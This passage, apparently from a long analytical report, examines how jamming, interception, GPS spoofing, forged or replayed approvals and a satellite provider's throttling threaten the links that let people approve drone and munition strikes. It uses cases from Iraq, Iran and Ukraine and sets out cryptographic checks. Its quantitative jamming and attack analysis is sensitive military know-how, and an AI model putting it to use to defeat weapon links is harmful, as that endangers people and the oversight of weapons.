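| 1 km | 1,000 (30 dB) | 14 | 1 | 0.2 s | 100 s |

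In every row, the radio resists jamming by sending fewer bits per second, so pictures take longer to arrive. At a kilometre from the jammer, the command still takes a fifth of a second, which no operator would notice, but the picture takes more than a minute and a half. Sharper pictures take longer at the same data rate. One that shows what people are holding, at the resolution Adomeit's observers needed, takes about 35 seconds on CODE's link and 70 seconds at 25 kilobits per second.

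The table assumes a radio that can slow down as far as necessary, but many radios have a minimum data rate. When jamming exceeds what that rate can withstand, commands fail too. Real jamming is also less uniform than random noise across the band. *Design and Evaluation of Next-Generation Cellular Networks* (2026) describes tests of stationary jammers against a Wi-Fi network, using real radios and an emulator. Throughput loss depended on the jammer's distance, as theory predicts, but also on whether the jammer concentrated its power in a narrow band or spread it over a wide one.

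Video can be the weak point even without jamming. *ReDrone5G* (2026) reports a field trial of drones that sent video, telemetry and control messages at the same time over 5G mobile networks. The public network kept the drones working but did not consistently meet the targets for video throughput and delay. A private network carried more video with less delay on average, but the timing of its control messages varied more.

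### Why the two directions fail separately

A jammer affects receivers, not transmitters, so its interference has to reach the operator's antenna to block images and the weapon's antenna to block commands. GlobalSpec's *EW 102*, an extract from an electronic warfare textbook, gives the example of a drone whose pictures an enemy can jam only at the ground station. The two links also often use different frequencies. According to Microwaves & RF's *Making Use Of UAV Bandwidth*, the Tactical Common Data Link, a US standard for drones, sends commands between 15.15 and 15.35 GHz and pictures between 14.40 and 14.83 GHz, so the pictures get about twice as much spectrum.

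Warrington ranks blocking both directions of the link as the jammer's best result and blocking one as the second best. But against a weapon that needs approval, blocking either direction for long enough is as good as blocking both.

The command receiver is more exposed to jamming than the operator's receiver because it is on the weapon, which flies towards the enemy while the operator stays behind. If the example's jammer is 5 kilometres beyond the weapon, on a straight line from the operator, J/S is 40 at the weapon but only 4.4 at the operator, 15 kilometres from the jammer. The same calculation gives 225 kilobits per second for the link to the operator, compared with 25 for the link to the weapon. Hills may protect the operator further, since a jammer on the ground often has a clear line of sight to a drone but not to a distant antenna behind a ridge.

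But the image receiver has to take in far more data than the command receiver. Rochus says the wide-band television channel from the aircraft is generally the most vulnerable part of the link. BREVEL, a Franco-German reconnaissance drone of the 1990s, needed 10 kilobits per second for commands and 10 megabits per second for video. If both signals were spread over equal bandwidths, the commands would have a thousand times the processing gain of the video, or 30 dB more.

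Which direction fails first therefore depends on how close the weapon is to the jammer. In the example, with the weapon 5 kilometres away, a snapshot takes 0.44 seconds to reach the operator and the 200-bit answer takes 8 milliseconds to come back. The image link cannot carry live video at 4 megabits per second, because its Shannon limit is 2.9 megabits per second. With the weapon 500 metres from the jammer, the snapshot takes 0.9 seconds and the answer takes 0.8 seconds, and at 100 metres the answer takes 20 seconds.

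Those last few hundred metres matter if the jammer is next to the target, as it would be when guarding an air-defence launcher. By then the munition has probably received approval, but an abort may not reach it. A munition diving at 50 metres per second covers 500 metres in ten seconds, and its command link gets slower as it nears the jammer.

A drone's command receiver also picks up more ordinary radio traffic at altitude. For *Reliability of Wi-Fi, LTE, and 5G-Based UAV RC Links in ISM Bands* (2025), Lee, Maeng and colleagues hung a radio receiver from a tethered balloon over a street festival at North Carolina State University. At heights of up to 170 metres, signals in a common Wi-Fi band were up to 16.66 dB stronger than on the ground, a factor of 46, because the balloon had a clear line of sight to so many transmitters. *Interference-Asymmetric UAV Remote Control Links* (2025), also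 by Lee, Maeng and colleagues, reports that readings varied by more than 20 dB in some mobile phone bands and by nearly 30 dB in one, though other bands varied much less. These measurements show that, even without deliberate jamming, a drone can have trouble receiving its operator's commands while the operator receives the drone's signals well.

Jamming the command link can also reduce how much image data gets through. In mobile networks and many drone radios, the receiver acknowledges each block of data, and the sender repeats any block for which no acknowledgement arrives. Acknowledgements for pictures travel over the command link. In a simulation by Lee and colleagues, making the command direction 15 dB worse than the image direction reduced average image throughput by about 44 percentage points compared with perfect acknowledgements. A difference of 5 dB had little effect. The simulation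 may overstate the loss for a weapon, because it did not count blocks that arrived safely if their acknowledgements were lost, even though the operator would still have those parts of the picture. A weapon could also send pictures with enough redundancy to need no acknowledgements, but each picture would then require more data.

### What each countermeasure costs

The simplest remedy is more transmitter power. To carry 4-megabit video in the 10 MHz band with a 10 dB margin, the example's transmitter would need 160 watts instead of 1. According to Rochus, the link equipment on a small military drone can normally draw at most 200 watts in total, and a transmitter radiates only part of the power it draws. Power is easier to supply on the operator's side, where a ground generator can provide 100 watts for the command link. But the enemy also has generators, and can match a hundredfold increase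 in transmitter power by increasing its jamming power by the same factor.

Frequency hopping makes a jammer spread its power over a wider range. The transmitter and receiver jump together between channels in a secret order. If they hop across 100 MHz instead of 10, a jammer that covers the whole range has a tenth as much power in each channel, and the protected data rate in the example rises from 25 to 250 kilobits per second. A jammer that concentrates on one channel blocks only the hops that land there, and the sender can spread each piece of the message over several hops so error correction can repair the gaps. A reactive jammer, which detects the channel in use and then transmits on it, is harder to beat, and the radios have to hop before its interference arrives.

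Frequency hopping uses up spectrum that other units need. This didn't matter much when there were few drones, but Microwaves & RF warned that the older Common Data Link would become congested with more than a handful of them in a small area. A force that launches dozens of munitions at once has to divide the band among them or accept interference between them.

Directional antennas help more than either, provided there is room to carry and aim them. A dish at the transmitter concentrates power towards the receiver, and a second dish at the receiver picks up little of what arrives from the side. Rochus calculates that a 100-kilometre link at 15 GHz in bad weather would need less than 1 watt of transmitter power with directional antennas, but 1.2 million watts with antennas that radiate equally in all directions. A directional receiving antenna also weakens jamming from outside its main beam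 by at least 20 dB, and by more than 40 dB if it is carefully designed.

If the weapon in the example had an antenna that pointed back at the operator and weakened the jammer's signal from behind by 20 dB, the protected rate for commands would rise from 25 kilobits to 2.5 megabits per second. A directional antenna may not help at the operator's end, because the jammer is directly behind the weapon from there, and a dish aimed at the weapon is also aimed at the jammer.

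These antennas also have to stay pointed at the other end of the link while the drone turns. BREVEL's ground terminal weighed about 160 kilograms and needed elaborate stabilisation, while the equipment on the aircraft weighed only about 10 kilograms. Narrow beams from small antennas require high frequencies, which need a clear line of sight. A drone at 1,500 metres can communicate over 180 kilometres of flat ground, but Rochus warns that even slightly hilly terrain can cut this to less than 100.

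A nulling antenna combines the signals from several small antennas so that those from the jammer's direction cancel out. *Communications Networks to Support Integrated Intelligence, Surveillance, Reconnaissance, and Strike Operations* (Ghashghai, 2004), a study for the US Air Force by the research organisation RAND, puts the benefit on aircraft at 20 to 60 dB. The figure depends on the aircraft's movement and the number of antenna elements and active jammers. An antenna with *n* elements can cancel at most *n* − 1 jammers, so the enemy can respond with several cheap ones in different places. If a jammer is directly behind the wanted transmitter, a null aimed at it would also cancel the transmitter's signal.

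A relay shortens the distance each signal travels. With a second drone halfway between operator and weapon, the worst J/S on the command path falls from 40 to 10, and the protected rate rises fourfold to 100 kilobits per second. Modern tactical drones can pass data along a mesh of such relays. Angelopoulou (2026) examines these networks, together with electronically steered antennas, as ways to keep a drone connected. But each relay is another aircraft the enemy can shoot down, and passing on a message takes extra time or a second frequency.

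Lasers avoid radio jamming. Their beams are very narrow, carry a great deal of data and are hard to detect. But clouds and rain absorb them, so Ghashghai recommended them mainly above 12 kilometres, where there is little cloud. The beam must also stay fixed on a distant receiver while the aircraft vibrates. Lasers are therefore poorly suited to a small munition searching for targets under the clouds. Some drones instead trail an optical fibre, which emits no radio signal. *Combined Control of Unmanned Aerial Vehicles Under Electronic Warfare Conditions* proposes using fibre on the way to the target area and protected radio on the way back.

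### The Common Data Link in 2004

The Common Data Link, which US reconnaissance aircraft used to send imagery, could carry up to 274 megabits per second. In Ghashghai's example of a large aircraft, the link dropped to 10 megabits per second under jamming, which gained about 14 dB of protection. This gain matched the loss in data rate almost exactly, since a 27-fold reduction is also about 14 dB.

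Ghashghai calculated that this would not be enough against powerful ground jammers. Slowing the link further to 2 megabits per second and spreading the signal over 250 MHz would gain about 20 dB. A large receiving antenna would bring the total to 50 dB, which seemed adequate for links shorter than 20 kilometres. Adding a nulling antenna would raise it to about 90 dB and make long links robust even against the strongest jammer in the study, a 250-kilowatt directional transmitter.

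The study assumed that a future radar might produce 37-megapixel images at 8 bits per pixel. Sending one such image takes about a second at 274 megabits per second, 30 seconds at 10 and two and a half minutes at 2. Ghashghai suggested letting software choose a few small areas of the image to send, though, as with any cropping, this risks leaving something out.

The study, which considered aircraft that could carry heavy equipment, concluded that communications did not seem to be a major technical obstacle, though solving the problems could be expensive. A phased-array antenna with 250 elements, a flat panel that steers its beam electronically, weighed an estimated 45 pounds (20 kilograms) with its controller and power supply. Electronics have shrunk since 2004, but an antenna's size still determines how narrow a beam it can form at a given frequency, and a munition small enough for a soldier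 to carry has little room for an antenna.

### Sending a picture reveals the sender

An enemy within range can pick up a radio signal and work out where it comes from, even without decoding it. Sending images reveals the weapon's position, and sending commands reveals the operator's. The enemy can then aim a jammer more accurately or fire at the transmitter. BREVEL's designers let the crew work more than a kilometre from the ground antenna, because some missiles home in on radio transmissions.

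Long messages are easier to detect than short ones because a receiver can add up the signal's energy over time until it stands out from the noise. Ghashghai calculated that a receiver listening to a 1 MHz band for ten seconds could detect a signal of about −145 dBm (decibels relative to a thousandth of a watt). A transmission lasting only ten milliseconds would have to be nearly −130 dBm, or about 30 times as strong. In free space, the listener would have to be five to six times closer to detect it.

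In the example, the 200-bit approval takes about ten milliseconds to send, and the snapshot takes four seconds, about 400 times as long. On a clear link running at 4 megabits per second, the weapon could send the same snapshot in 25 milliseconds. By forcing the radio down to 25 kilobits per second, the jammer gives listeners 160 times as long to find it while it transmits the snapshot.

Countermeasures to jamming differ in how they affect detection. More power overcomes the jammer but makes the signal easier to detect. Nulling antennas resist jamming but don't hide the transmission. Spreading the signal over a wider band helps with both, because anyone trying to detect it has to search more spectrum and takes in more noise. A narrow beam also helps with both, if little of its power leaks at the sides. BREVEL could reduce its transmitter power to what the conditions required, so its signal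 was hardest to detect when nobody was jamming it.

A weapon that needs an operator's permission to strike can search without transmitting, but it has to send its largest message shortly before the strike, probably within range of the target's defenders. *Data Links Functions, Attributes and Latency*, an open textbook chapter from Kansas State University Libraries, notes that people who detect a drone's transmissions may realise they are being watched and hide or stop what they are doing. A launcher crew that detects the transmission may drive away before the operator has finished examining the picture. If the operator is unsure and needs a second picture, sending it doubles the weapon's exposure.

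### How much protection is worth buying

An engineer can always imagine a stronger jammer, so a requirement to resist any jamming has no clear stopping point. In *RPVs, Data Links, and the Jamming Threat*, a RAND paper on remotely piloted vehicles, Ellis (1977) proposed buying just enough resistance that the enemy would gain as much by spending the same money on shooting the aircraft down as on jamming. Beyond that point, better radios bring little benefit, because the enemy will turn to guns and missiles.

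Ellis also compared better radios with buying more aircraft to overwhelm the jammers. That comparison looks different for munitions that a force expects to lose anyway. If a radio with a steerable antenna costs as much as the rest of the munition, a commander may prefer two munitions with poor links to one with a good link.

Ellis would measure success by results such as the number of targets destroyed or the movement of the front line. Those measures suit a link meant to help find and hit targets, but they don't count a strike that an operator refuses after seeing a school bus in the picture. A force that used them to decide what protection to buy would pay for enough capacity to approve strikes, and could easily judge that the extra capacity for a clear picture was not worth the money.

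## How attacks on the network can forge, delay or withhold permission

A jammed link is usually obvious because the picture freezes or breaks up, and the operator knows that the weapon may be out of reach. Other attacks are harder to notice because the link still seems to work. An enemy may watch the pictures, change them, or send approvals that no operator gave. The company or government that runs the network can also cut the operator off. The link then goes dead, but the operator may not know whether a jammer, a fault or somebody's decision caused it. Stronger radios don't solve these problems, since they also carry false messages.

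### Pictures the enemy can watch

In December 2008, US forces in Iraq captured a Shiite militant whose laptop held video from American drones, and in July 2009 they found more drone video on other laptops. The Lawrence Journal-World's *Insurgents intercepted drone spy video feeds* reported that fighters had used commercial software costing as little as $25.95 to pick up the video from Predators, remotely piloted aircraft that can carry missiles. The drones sent the video without encryption, so the fighters could receive it without breaking into anything. Dale Meyerrose, who had helped introduce the drones in the 1990s, compared the fighters to criminals listening to a police scanner.

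Defence officials confirmed the interceptions. One said there was no evidence that militants had jammed the drones or taken control of them. Another knew of at least one interception in Afghanistan but did not know how often it had happened there.

A drone's crew has no way of noticing that someone is intercepting its video, because the video still reaches them as usual and the aircraft still obeys their commands. A receiver that only listens gives off no signal, so Ghashghai describes such receivers as silent threats that are difficult to locate. US forces learned from captured laptops that drone video was being intercepted, months or more after the interceptions began.

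An enemy who intercepts a weapon's request for permission to strike gets a more precise warning than one who only detects the transmission, because the picture in the request shows which object the weapon has found. An enemy who saw many requests, and which of them led to strikes, could also learn what convinces operators and build better decoys.

The US military had known about the weakness for more than a decade but assumed that its adversaries could not exploit it. The Christian Science Monitor's *Iran hijacked US drone, says Iranian engineer* dates that knowledge to the Bosnia campaign of the mid-1990s. By the time the Pentagon set out to encrypt all its drone video from Iraq, Afghanistan and Pakistan, it had at least 600 unmanned vehicles and thousands of ground stations. Encryption adds very little data to a message, so it uses almost none of the link's capacity. Most of the cost comes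 from refitting equipment and supplying every aircraft and ground station with the right secret keys.

### Pictures that mislead the operator

An enemy who can alter the picture the operator sees can cause or prevent a strike without interfering with the command link. Someone who controls a relay might replace a new image with an older one of the same street, or malware on the operator's computer might do so after the new image had arrived intact. The operator would see a sharp, normal picture and answer in good faith, and the weapon would act on an authentic answer. The result would look like the operator's mistake. If the only copy of the original picture was on the munition and was destroyed with it, nobody could compare it with the one the operator saw.

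A real picture can also have false information attached to it. A weapon normally reports its position along with the image, and it often gets that position from GPS. An attacker can make that position wrong by spoofing, which means sending false signals that a receiver accepts as real. Iran said it used spoofing to capture an American drone.

In December 2011 the CIA lost an RQ-170 Sentinel, a stealthy reconnaissance drone. An unnamed Iranian engineer told The Christian Science Monitor that Iranian specialists first jammed its communications, which put it on autopilot. He said they then sent it false GPS signals, so that it landed in Iran while its navigation system placed it at its home base in Afghanistan. They did not have to break the codes protecting its commands, according to the engineer. He blamed the damage to its underside on a difference of a few metres in altitude between the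 landing site and the base.

US officials eventually confirmed that Iran had the drone, and Iran showed it on television, largely intact. How Iran got it is still disputed. One US official told AP that it had malfunctioned and that "the Iranians had nothing to do with it". Ted Beneigh, an expert on unmanned aircraft at Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University, thought interference with its GPS "highly unlikely" because the military signals use classified codes. Robert Densmore, a former US Navy electronic warfare specialist, told the Monitor that changing a drone's course this way was "certainly possible". *RQ-170 drone's ambush facts spilled by Iranian engineer* (Owano, 2011) reported that others familiar with GPS considered the method technically possible but would not bet on it. The engineer's account is plausible, but it comes from a single anonymous source with an interest in the story.

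Although the RQ-170's operators were not deciding whether to approve a strike, a false position could mislead operators who have to make that decision. If a weapon's reported position is wrong by 500 metres, a control screen like CODE's may show a hospital safely outside the blast area when it is actually next to the target. The operator's computer has put a real photograph in the wrong place on an accurate map. Software can catch some of these errors by comparing roads and buildings in the photograph with those on the map.

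### Approvals the operator never gave

A single false command can make a drone crash, deliver it to the enemy or send it to attack a friendly target, according to a textbook chapter from Kansas State University Libraries. A forged approval would make a supervised weapon strike while the operator was still studying the video. If the video then ended, the operator might suspect jamming or a crash, and any surviving record on the weapon would show that it had received permission.

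In a replay attack, an enemy records a genuine message, such as an approval to strike, and sends it again later. Encryption alone does not prevent this, because the attacker can repeat a message without being able to read it. If the weapon accepted the copy, an approval given in the morning to strike a launcher could authorise a strike on something else in the afternoon.

Attackers can also break into the operator's computer, and malware reached the ground systems for American drones in 2011. In October that year, *Wired* magazine's Danger Room blog reported that a virus had infected computers at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada, where crews flew Predators and Reapers, which are larger armed drones, over Afghanistan and other countries. The Los Angeles Times' *Combat drones' computer systems reportedly infected with virus* (2011) summarised the report, which relied on unnamed sources. The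 sources described a "keylogger", a program that records what people type. It had survived several attempts to remove it, and specialists did not know how far it had spread or whether anyone had planted it.

The Air Force disputed much of this. According to Air Force Space Command's *Malware Did Not Affect U.S. Air Force Remotely Piloted Aircraft Operations* (2011), the malware was a common type that steals login details, not a keylogger, and it could not transmit video or corrupt files. The Air Force found it on portable hard drives used to move information between systems. The infected computers supported drone operations but were separate from the system pilots used to fly the aircraft.

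Accounts also differ on who discovered the malware at Creech. The Air Force said that its network defence unit, the 24th Air Force, detected it on 15 September and told the base. *Get Hacked, Don't Tell* (Shachtman, 2011) reported that officials at Creech had known for two weeks without telling the 24th, which found out by reading Danger Room. Both accounts agree that the malware reached computers supporting armed drones, but neither reports that it sent a command or changed a mission.

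Even by the Air Force's milder account, the malware infected a stand-alone network, so keeping that network separate from others had not kept the malware out. A program that steals login details could let an intruder act as an authorised user. If a login is enough to approve a strike, the intruder could send the weapon a properly formed approval from the right computer, and no check on the radio link would find anything wrong with it.

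### Losing the satellite service

Satellite links can reach far behind the front and are often hard to jam from the ground. Ukrainian forces therefore came to depend on Starlink, the satellite internet service of the American company SpaceX, and its military version, Starshield. An operator who uses such a service also depends on the people who control it.

On the night of 13–14 October 2026, Starshield terminals on Ukrainian drones and vehicles began to lose their connections when they moved fast. Stanciuc's *‘We lose Starlink and lose the interceptor’* (2026) reports cut-off speeds between 72 and 161 kilometres per hour, depending on the vehicle and unit. Meduza's *How Ukraine’s military uses Starlink* (2026) reports that the limit fell from about 160 to between 60 and 80 kilometres per hour the next day, then rose again. Ukrainian officials said nobody had warned their forces.

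One Ukrainian corps told Reuters that Starlink connections dropped for 10 to 20 seconds at only 110 to 120 kilometres per hour, and that the drones kept moving but became harder to control (*Ukraine says SpaceX limits Starlink operations, disrupting military*, The Straits Times, 2026). A drone travels between 300 and 670 metres during each interruption. Units cancelled some missions. Another commander said the limit had halted strikes by his unit's Hornet drones, including missions in which one drone with a satellite terminal relayed the connection to others, so that a single lost connection can cut off the whole group.

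People flew most of these missions by remote control, so a lost connection affected them immediately. A munition that flies itself and needs a person only to approve the strike might cope better at first. But suppose the connection had a speed limit of 161 kilometres per hour. While the munition circled at 100 kilometres per hour in search of a target, it could send its picture and receive approval as usual, with no sign of a problem. Once it dived at 180 kilometres per hour (50 metres per second), it would lose the connection, and the operator could no longer abort the strike.

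Testing the connection beforehand might not reveal it either. Ukrainian President Volodymyr Zelensky said that his forces took vehicles with Starshield into other European countries for speed tests, and that the terminals worked normally there. *Starshield speed restrictions apply only to Russian-occupied territories* (Myronyshena, 2026) cites a senior member of the Ukrainian military who said the limits applied only over Ukrainian land held by Russia. Ukraine already could not use Starshield against targets inside Russia. *Zelensky says Starshield restrictions give Russia more room to attack* (Hourani, 2026) describes the new limits as partly extending that ban to the occupied areas. The provider can therefore decide where a person can supervise a weapon, and can move the boundary without telling the operator.

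Accounts of who made the decision have changed several times. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, wrote on 14 October that the US government owned and controlled Starshield. Reuters reported the next day, citing two US officials, that the order had come from inside the White House. President Donald Trump denied ordering it. According to CBS News' *Ukraine says Starlink speeds restored as Elon Musk admits SpaceX throttled service*, on 24 October Zelensky announced that normal speeds had returned, and Musk acknowledged that SpaceX had throttled the service. According to *Full speed returned to Ukraine's satellite links on Saturday morning* (Zoria, 2026), Musk now said "we simply enforced our terms" and that the company had closed a gap Ukrainian troops were using for drone strikes.

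Ukraine's trouble with Starshield returned in November. EconoTimes' *Ukraine Reports Starshield Limits; SpaceX Tells Axios It Made No Change* (2026) reports SpaceX's denial that it had changed anything. According to Cook's *The real cost of Ukraine's Starshield limits* (2026), Zelensky said the company had blamed "some kind of technical issue", but he did not believe it. Two military sources told Myronyshena on 27 November that the restrictions were causing heavy drone losses and cancelled missions. On 6 December, Zelensky told the American channel Newsmax that access was still limited, according to the Russian outlet Lenta.ru's *Доступ украинских военных к Starshield остался ограниченным* (2026).

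Musk has admitted that SpaceX deliberately slowed the service in October, but his admission does not establish whether the White House asked for this. The cause of the November disruption remains in dispute. One officer compared the October limit to a nuclear strike, but Andrii Biletskyi, who commands Ukraine's Third Army Corps, said it had affected military operations only briefly and hurt civilians more.

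Satellite networks also fail by accident. On 24 July 2025, a failure in SpaceX's software took Starlink down worldwide for about two and a half hours, including along the Ukrainian front. An operator who loses the connection cannot tell whether a software fault or a political decision caused it. In November 2026, even the president of the country using the service could not get an explanation he trusted.

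A provider can also protect people from an enemy's weapons by restricting access. In late 2025, a Russian unit was using Starlink terminals to guide drones by video against vehicles on the main Ukrainian supply road in the western Donbas. SpaceX introduced its first speed limits in early 2026 to stop such attacks. According to Meduza, Ukrainian terminals kept working under these limits because they had access to Starshield's protocols. The October limits affected terminals that the earlier ones had not.

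A force can reduce its dependence on a single network by using a second satellite service or its own radio relays, though this adds some weight and expense. The backup has to be independent in practice, because two services that use the same satellites or need the same government's consent can fail together.

### How a weapon can check an approval

Cryptography offers good protection against forged and altered messages, and it adds little data to a message. Encryption hides the content, and an authentication code shows whether the message is genuine. The sender's computer calculates the code from the message and a secret key, and the receiver repeats the calculation. If anyone has changed even one bit of the message, the two codes will not match.

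A sequence number prevents replays, because the weapon rejects any number it has already accepted. A time stamp lets the weapon detect a genuine approval that a relay has held back and delivered late. The maximum age of an approval the weapon should accept depends on how quickly the scene may change.

The weapon also has to verify exactly what the operator approved. The operator's computer can calculate a fingerprint of the picture, a short number that changes if the picture does, and use it to calculate the authentication code. The weapon does the same with its own stored copy of the picture. The codes match only if both pictures are identical, and the fingerprint never has to cross the link. The computer can use the same method to tie the approval to a target track, the software's running record of where one object is.

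All of this fits into the 200-bit approval used in the jamming examples. One possible layout has 8 bits for the decision, 16 for the request number, 32 for the sequence number, 32 for the time and 96 for the authentication code, for a total of 184 bits. A random guess at a 96-bit code has about one chance in 8 × 10²⁸ of being right. Adding a code of that length to a 12.5 kB picture makes it only 0.1 per cent larger.

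Exact matching works badly on a poor link. If jamming destroys one corner of the picture, the operator may still see the launcher clearly, but the fingerprints will differ and the weapon will reject the approval. The computers could instead divide the picture into 25 blocks and fingerprint each one. The approval would then need 25 more bits to show which blocks the operator saw.

If every munition holds the same secret key, an enemy who recovers one that failed to explode may also be able to forge approvals for the rest. Giving each munition its own key limits the damage. Another solution is a digital signature, which the operator creates with a private key and the munition checks with a public key that cannot create new signatures. A common type of signature is 512 bits long, which brings the whole approval to 600 bits. Sending it takes 24 milliseconds at 25 kilobits per second, but 0.6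 seconds a kilometre from the jammer, where the example link carries only 1 kilobit per second.

Each check leaves some weaknesses:

| Failure | Main defence | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The enemy watches the video | Encryption | The enemy can still detect that the weapon is transmitting |
| Someone alters a picture on the way | Authentication code on the picture | Malware can alter it before the weapon adds the code, or after the operator's computer checks it |
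| Someone forges an approval | Authentication code or signature on the approval | An intruder with the key, or with control of the operator's computer, can produce valid approvals |
| Someone repeats an old approval | Sequence number | A weapon that restarts in flight may forget which numbers it has accepted |
| A genuine approval arrives late | Time stamp | GPS spoofing can also change the weapon's clock, unless it keeps its own time |
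| The weapon applies an approval to the wrong object | Tie to the picture and track | The software may follow a passing truck and still call it by the launcher's track number |

Keeping the key in a separate device, with a button the operator must press, makes the key harder to steal. But an infected computer could show the operator one picture and send the device the fingerprint of another. To prevent that, the device must check and display the picture itself, which makes it larger and more complicated and adds software that could contain flaws.

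### What cryptography cannot prove or deliver

Authentication verifies which key produced a message, not whether its contents are true. If the camera films an inflatable decoy, the weapon will send a picture of the decoy that passes authentication. A spoofed GPS position will also arrive with a valid code, because the weapon processes it as a real position.

Learned compression adds to the problem because the fingerprint covers only the description sent over the link, not the details the operator's computer fills in. If the computer invents some of those details, every check will still succeed, even though the weapon never sent the image the operator approved.

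Cryptography cannot restore a missing message. An attacker who controls a relay can block messages without breaking the encryption, and could let an approval through and then block the abort. Encryption makes it harder to tell which message to block if approvals, refusals and aborts all have the same length. But the attacker may still guess from the timing, because an abort can only follow an approval.

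The operator's computer could also send a numbered message every second, even when the operator had nothing to send. At 184 bits each, these messages would use less than 1 per cent of a 25-kilobit link, and the weapon could detect within a second or two that they had stopped. But the operator would transmit far more often, which would help the enemy find the transmitter. The weapon would also still have no way to determine whether the operator had been trying to call off the strike.

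## What the war in Ukraine shows about links under jamming

First-person-view (FPV) drones, small aircraft that a pilot steers by live video, need their link until impact. Both Russia and Ukraine have used them since late 2022. According to the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, the pilot wears a virtual reality headset and often flies the drone straight into the target. The link is most likely to fail in the last few seconds of flight.

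Terrain is one reason a drone can lose its link near the target. Suppose the pilot's antenna stands on a 10-metre mast, the target is a truck 10 kilometres away, and a line of trees 15 metres high grows 100 metres in front of the truck. Once the drone drops below about 15 metres, the trees block its line of sight to the antenna. If it descends at 10 degrees, the trees block the last 86 metres of its flight. At 20 metres per second, the drone takes more than four seconds to fly that distance, and a truck moving at 36 kilometres per hour travels over 40 metres in that time.

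Jammers near the target also interfere with the steering commands, most strongly as the drone closes in. The video signal is already weak when the drone is just above the ground, and losing either the video or the controls can make it miss.

### How often the drones get through

Published success rates vary widely, and none of them isolates the effect of jamming. *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (Jajcay, 2025) draws on six months with a Ukrainian FPV team in one of the most active sectors of the Donbas front in 2024 and 2025. Jalopnik's *Why Cheap FPV Drones Aren't The Future Of Airpower* reports Jajcay's calculation that around 20 to 30 per cent of strike missions succeeded. Jamming caused only some of the failures. Parts broke, a big tree could block the signal, and rain or nightfall could keep the drones on the ground. One team's record is also weak evidence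 about quieter sectors or better equipment.

A Russian counter-drone unit gave a much lower success rate in an older report. It told the newspaper Izvestia that 90 per cent of Ukrainian FPV drones failed to reach their targets, according to EurAsian Times' *90% Ukrainian FVP Drones ‘Fall Prey’ To Russian EW Attacks*. The unit had an obvious interest in reporting a high failure rate, and the report covers only the part of the front around Bakhmut. Distance and terrain also caused some of the losses there.

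Osborne's *Ukraine Uses 80% Drones For Russian Target Strikes* reports Ukrainian defence officials' claim that drones struck more than 800,000 Russian targets in 2025. The officials credit drones with 80 per cent of the destruction of Russian personnel, equipment and vehicles, and artillery, aircraft and missiles with the rest. They do not say how many drones Ukraine launched, so nobody can calculate a success rate. The claim is compatible with Jajcay's experience, because an army that can afford four cheap drones for each hit can still do enormous damage.

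These figures also don't show whether the pilot could see enough to judge the strike, which is what matters most for human approval. A mission counts as a success if the drone hits its target, even if the pilot lost the picture 200 metres out. A mission that a pilot called off after noticing a civilian would count as a failure, if anyone recorded it at all.

### New frequencies and more relays

The simplest response to jamming is to move the radio link to a frequency the jammer does not cover. This works until the enemy finds the new frequency, so both sides have to keep changing their equipment. Trees and hills can still block the signal on the new frequency.

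A relay aircraft helps with both problems. In the example above, a relay 300 metres up and 2 kilometres from the truck would have a clear view over the trees to the ground beside the truck. It is also much closer to the drone than the pilot is, so the signals between the relay and the drone are stronger. Russia's KB Valkyriya has presented a "mothership" of this kind, the RD-8. The Institute for the Study of War says the RD-8 reportedly communicates by radio, Starlink or mobile networks at up to 150 kilometres, and carries two FPV drones with three-kilogram warheads. The manufacturer also advertises its RD aircraft as repeaters.

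In a mesh network, every radio sends its own messages and relays those of other radios. If jamming blocks one radio, the network automatically routes messages around it. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s RAM-2X Drones Hit 150 km Behind Lines, Outsmarting Russian Defenses* cites Russian commentators who say that the RAM-2X, a Ukrainian strike drone, uses encrypted mesh radios from the American company Silvus.

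The benefit comes from spare routes. If a message must pass through a chain of three relays that each work 80 per cent of the time, it gets through 51 per cent of the time. A second, independent chain raises this to 76 per cent and a third to 88 per cent, though three chains require nine relays. In practice the gain is smaller because one jammer can block several neighbouring relays at once.

Russia has put mesh radios on long-range attack drones as well. According to Moroziuk (2026), in *'Very difficult to defeat'*, these drones now carry cameras and use mesh networks for precise strikes on Kyiv, with video of the kind that once came mainly from small FPV drones near the front. Ukraine uses satellites for a similar purpose. Operators send commands to the Zozulia, a heavy attack drone, over satellite internet from a control room that can be anywhere in Ukraine, according to Farrell (2026),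 in *Inside the Ukrainian drone unit controlling Russian-occupied Crimea’s highways*.

These links let people choose targets at distances where drones used to need fixed coordinates. But relays are extra aircraft that the enemy can shoot down, and a satellite provider can restrict its service, as Ukrainian units found in October 2026.

### Fibre-optic cable

A fibre-optic drone unwinds a thin glass fibre from a spool as it flies. The fibre carries full video to the pilot and commands back to the drone as pulses of light, so radio jammers have no effect on the link and tree lines do not block it. The drone also sends no radio signal that could reveal its position. In November 2026 Russia stepped up its use of fibre-controlled Molniyas, cheap fixed-wing attack drones that fly at about 50 metres and are hard to detect, according to NV's *Russia deploys fiber-optic Molniya drones flying at 50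 meters, immune to jamming* (2026).

Of the responses to jamming, cable is the best for human supervision. The pilot can watch the target move until impact, which makes it much easier to identify than in a still picture. The pilot can also steer away at the last moment if a civilian appears. If a weapon searched for targets by itself, an operator could use the same cable to approve them.

Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%*, reports that drones controlled by fibre-optic cable have grown from about a fifth to 70 per cent of those used by Ukraine's National Guard. StrategyPage's *Winning* puts the share at 32 per cent for Ukraine and 24 per cent for Russia, but gives no source. The Kyiv Independent, by contrast, describes Ukraine as far less reliant on cable than Russia. The National Guard is only one part of Ukraine's forces, and the sources may be counting different kinds of drone. The growth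 within the National Guard is therefore better evidence than any comparison between the two countries.

A fibre-optic cable limits where a drone can go. The drone cannot fly further than the cable reaches, and a longer cable adds weight. Flying around buildings or through woods can snag or break the fibre. The Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US military academy at West Point, mentions pictures of Ukrainian treetops littered with used cable.

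Cable has also become expensive. The Kyiv Independent reports that a 50-kilometre spool used to cost around $300 and now costs around $2,500, while a typical radio-controlled FPV drone can cost as little as $350. If the rest of a fibre-optic drone also costs $350, its total price has risen from about $650 to about $2,850.

Whether that price is worth paying depends on how many radio drones get through. If one in four does, each hit takes $1,400 worth of radio drones. At the old price, a fibre-optic drone cost less per hit if it succeeded more than 46 per cent of the time. At the new price, it would cost twice as much per hit as radio drones even if it never missed. It is cheaper only where fewer than about one in eight radio drones reaches its target, or where a shorter, cheaper spool is enough. An army may still pay more because it is short of trained pilots or because the target is worth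 far more than the drone.

### Terminal guidance

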